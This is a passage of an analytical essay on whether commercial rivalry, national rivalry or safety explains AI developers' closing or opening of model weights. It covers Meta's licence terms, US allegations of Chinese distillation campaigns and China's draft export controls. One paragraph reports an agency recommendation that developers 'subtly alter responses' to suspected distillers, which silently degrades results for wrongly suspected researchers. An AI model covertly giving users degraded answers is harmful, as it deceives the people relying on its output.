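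Safety concerns alone don't explain this history well. Muse Spark Open is far more capable than the Llama models Meta used to give away, so Meta had more reason for caution in October 2026 than in 2024. The model's extra safety training is a real precaution, but anyone with the weights can remove it with further training.

Commercial motives explain Meta's open releases better than national rivalry does. Nolan notes that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company gives up less revenue by publishing a model that few customers would have paid a premium for. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that light regulation of open models would also give Meta an advantage over those two rivals. National rivalry was part of the public argument, though Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign models and asked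 for help competing with them.

### Open weights with conditions

Meta requires a company with more than $20 million in revenue over the past 12 months to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 licence required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which meant a few of the largest technology firms. The new limit applies to many ordinary hosting companies.

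Meta's terms weaken the competition between hosts that usually keeps open models cheap. If every sizeable host needs Meta's agreement, Meta can ask for a share of the revenue or refuse a competitor. Meta now offers its own model service, so it competes with these hosts. A company that runs the model only for its own staff apparently needs no agreement, and developers are allowed to distil smaller models from it. Safety cannot explain the limit, because it depends on a company's revenue and not on how the model is used.

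Alibaba has divided its range similarly. In 2025 it offered its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its cloud service and published smaller ones. In 2026 it published a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters but restricted its commercial use. ChinaTalk lists the flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, separately from that model, so customers who want the flagship may still have to go to Alibaba. The split makes sense for a company that rents out computers, because a rival cloud that hosted its best model could take those customers.

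DeepSeek, which has no large cloud business to protect, still publishes under permissive terms.

### What American labs allege about copying

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

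The US National Security Agency, FBI, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency endorsed these complaints on 8 September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide where requests come from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

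The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but their public evidence does not establish how much it contributed. Billions of extracted tokens are few compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using for V3's main training; ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal later in training, as the projects that trained reasoning models on R1's answers found, so the number of tokens extracted doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained.

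Some details look wrong. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. None of the four Claude models on the list was available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, which would account for part of the list. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under the Apache licence for anyone to download and use. These apparent errors do not clear the companies, and the agencies may hold better evidence that they cannot publish.

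### What the accused companies reply

Moonshot denies distilling Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, though the agencies allege that it extracted "significant" data. DeepSeek responded to the earlier accusations in material published with R1's *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is true, a model can learn from a closed model's outputs without its developer ever querying the closed model, and banning accounts could not prevent this.

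American companies also learn from one another's models. Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training. OpenAI cited that admission when it announced it was withdrawing its models from Cursor, a coding tool whose maker now belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. Zuckerberg argues that "you can learn from anything you can observe", a principle that benefits Meta as it tries to catch up. The dispute is therefore between leading companies and followers as well as between America and China.

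### How fear of copying keeps models closed

A company that sells access to a model can limit how many questions a customer asks, close suspicious accounts and hide part of each answer. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up these defences. Rivals can generate as many answers as they can afford and train a new model on them, a method called distillation. They can also see the probability the original model gave to every possible next word, which teaches the new model more than the chosen word alone. Or they can build directly on the weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5.

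This explains why companies protect their newest models, but it is a much weaker explanation for older ones. The best open model was about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. If a company published a model a year after launching it, free alternatives would already be about nine months ahead, and a rival that wanted a teacher model would use one of them.

Closed developers may have other reasons to withhold old models. The weights reveal a model's size and design, parts of which the company may still use. An old model can also compete with the company's cheaper current ones, or it might have a dangerous ability that open models still lack. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after the model first appeared, the licence forbade using them to train other companies' models, so xAI was evidently still worried about copying.

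Efforts to prevent copying can make closed models less useful to legitimate users. The agencies recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, much as Anthropic did until researchers complained. A scientist wrongly suspected of distillation would get degraded results without knowing it and could publish conclusions based on them. If more developers follow the advice, researchers will have another reason to prefer open weights.

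### What Washington has and has not done

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options officials discussed, including limits on government purchases and public warnings about security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation.

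By mid-November officials had "stopped short of" restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. They were instead discussing a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to post on its website that it uses Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

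| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese models | Discussed, not adopted |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July, none imposed |
| Advisory on distillation | Issued in September, recommendations only |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion, no formal proposal |
| Ban on DeepSeek in Defense Department systems | Law since December 2025 |
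| Ban on Chinese models across the federal government | Recommended by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China |

Bans on government use are the most developed of these measures, but they cover only some models and some agencies. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and Congress ordered the Defense Department to remove the company's AI later that year. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

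The Commerce Department also considered in 2025 whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, although ChinaTechNews.com reports that listing the laboratories would block American access to their technology. The department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, and Z.ai has continued to publish models that Americans can download. It also offers them through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

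None of the measures in the table would stop an American company from publishing its weights. They would reduce demand for Chinese open models, and American developers such as Meta and Nvidia might publish more to fill the gap. National rivalry could therefore leave Americans with fewer foreign open models and more domestic ones.

The government's reasons are mostly about competitive advantage. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" between American companies and their rivals. If the government were concerned only with misuse, it would care how dangerous the resulting models were, regardless of who made them.

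### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence.

The licence requirement would apply to a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

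1. **Computing.** Developers trained it with at least 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic.
2. **Size.** It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. **Rank.** It is among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October, a fifth of the computing threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so others will follow. The ranking test could cover many more models because the ministries did not say whose rankings count. In October the three models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all Chinese, so each might qualify on use alone.

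Separate entries cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data. A developer could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer meets certain safety conditions. Exporting the weights may therefore require a licence even if the data never leaves China.

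#### How the draft treats open models

The ministries promise lighter treatment for open-source work. The controls would not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. Global Times quotes the commerce ministry as promising automatic licences for other exports involving open-source AI, so that they could go ahead as soon as the exporter registered them.

The treatment of a model's first release is less clear, because the model is not yet public and the exemption may not apply until afterwards. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases, since users don't sign a contract to download a model from Hugging Face. If so, a company would register, receive automatic approval and then publish. This would cause little delay as long as approval stayed automatic, but Beijing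 could later use the same procedure to block releases.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app or online service without a licence, but deploying it on computers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company unsure of the rules could avoid them by keeping its weights at home and selling access, as OpenAI does.

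#### What is already in force

The consultation on the licensing rules closed on 15 November. Two weeks later, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described their final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described them as a proposal, so they had not taken effect by then.

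Registration took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the final list replaces it, exporters must register before transferring any listed technology, including by licensing model weights to foreigners, and must also register transfers already under way. The promised concessions for open-source work are still only in the draft, so companies cannot yet treat them as exemptions.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments on the draft. ChinaTalk had predicted that developers would hurry to publish models above the thresholds before the rules became final, because anything already public would be exempt. Moonshot may have done that, or it may have found registration easy.

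#### Security or advantage

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Some entries fit that aim. They would ban exports of AI that writes and disguises malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that finds software flaws above a certain standard. Developers had already begun to reduce their models' hacking abilities in response.

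Other entries have little to do with misuse. The same announcement would restrict the design of advanced chips and methods for making solar cells, which can't be used as weapons. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Beijing chose industries in which China's lead is growing. ChinaTalk divides the AI entries into those that protect state security and those that protect intellectual property, and puts the ones on frontier models mainly in the second group. It also says the rules would let Beijing stop foreign takeovers, as it did when it forced Meta to reverse its purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus.

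The two-trillion-parameter threshold supports this reading. It is a poor measure of danger, since the much smaller GLM-5.3 is among the strongest open models at hacking, but it is better at identifying the models that cost the most to build and would be most valuable to a foreign competitor.

### Releases that rivalry produced

By Raschka's measure, the gap between open and closed models has moved up and down since 2024 without a clear trend, while American and Chinese politicians often talked about winning the AI race. If rivalry were closing off open release, the gap should have widened.

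Several American releases were partly responses to Chinese competition. Stanford researchers saw gpt-oss as one such response, and Zuckerberg named DeepSeek and Moonshot when he promised to release Muse Spark's weights. Baidu opened its models under pressure from other Chinese companies. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its Inkling models. Amazon published Ergo in December, citing customer demand.

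None of these releases led the frontier. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed, and Ergo appeared about six months behind the best closed models. This fits Jamison and Yu's finding that developers are less open with models near the frontier. Rivalry encourages companies that are behind to publish their models and leaders to hold theirs back, so the number of open models can grow while the strongest stay closed.

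Chinese developers have also replaced Meta as the main source of strong open models, so a decision in Beijing could now affect users everywhere more than Meta's brief move to closed models did.

### How much each cause explains

Commercial rivalry explains most of the closure so far. It accounts for the secrecy around GPT-4's design, Alibaba's choice to publish some models and withhold others, and Meta's revenue limit. It also explains why Meta closed and then reopened its models better than the safety reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2025. Of the three causes, only rivalry predicts both OpenAI's retreat from publishing and its partial return.

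Safety concerns have mostly led developers to delay models or reduce their abilities. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2 and postponed gpt-oss, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for about two weeks. Anthropic went further by limiting access to Mythos Preview, but it would probably have kept the model closed anyway. Its case is the hardest to judge because it has both safety and commercial reasons to keep models closed. Amodei has praised open models that lack dangerous abilities, yet Anthropic has retired old Claude models without publishing their weights.

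National rivalry has led to very few models being closed. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 temporarily made two models unavailable to everyone, but both were already closed models. China's registration rule is not known to have prevented any release. National rivalry could still become the most important cause of closure, because a government can stop every developer in its country from publishing at once, whereas a company that closes its models leaves room for a competitor to publish.

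These judgements are based on a small number of decisions, most of which the companies explained themselves. The table lists observations that would distinguish between the causes more reliably.

| Observation | Commercial rivalry | National rivalry | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops publishing after it takes the lead | Expected | Expected only if its government intervenes | Expected only if the new model is dangerous |
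| A closed developer publishes year-old models | Expected if they no longer earn money | Expected if foreign rivals already have better ones | Expected if they have no dangerous abilities that other open models lack |
| Domestic users get weights that foreigners cannot | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| A developer removes dangerous abilities and then publishes a model it would have withheld | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

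If Meta's next model overtakes those of OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta still publishes the weights promptly, the commercial explanation for release decisions will look weaker. If Meta keeps the weights private and cites safety, outsiders should check whether independent testers found the model more dangerous than existing open models.

China's final rules could provide another. If approval is truly automatic, the weights of future models with more than two trillion parameters should follow their announcement by about two weeks, as Kimi K3's did. If regulators delay only models with strong hacking or biological abilities, safety is probably their main concern. If they delay every large model, even those that testers consider harmless, while letting foreign customers pay to use the same models online, they are more likely protecting a national advantage.
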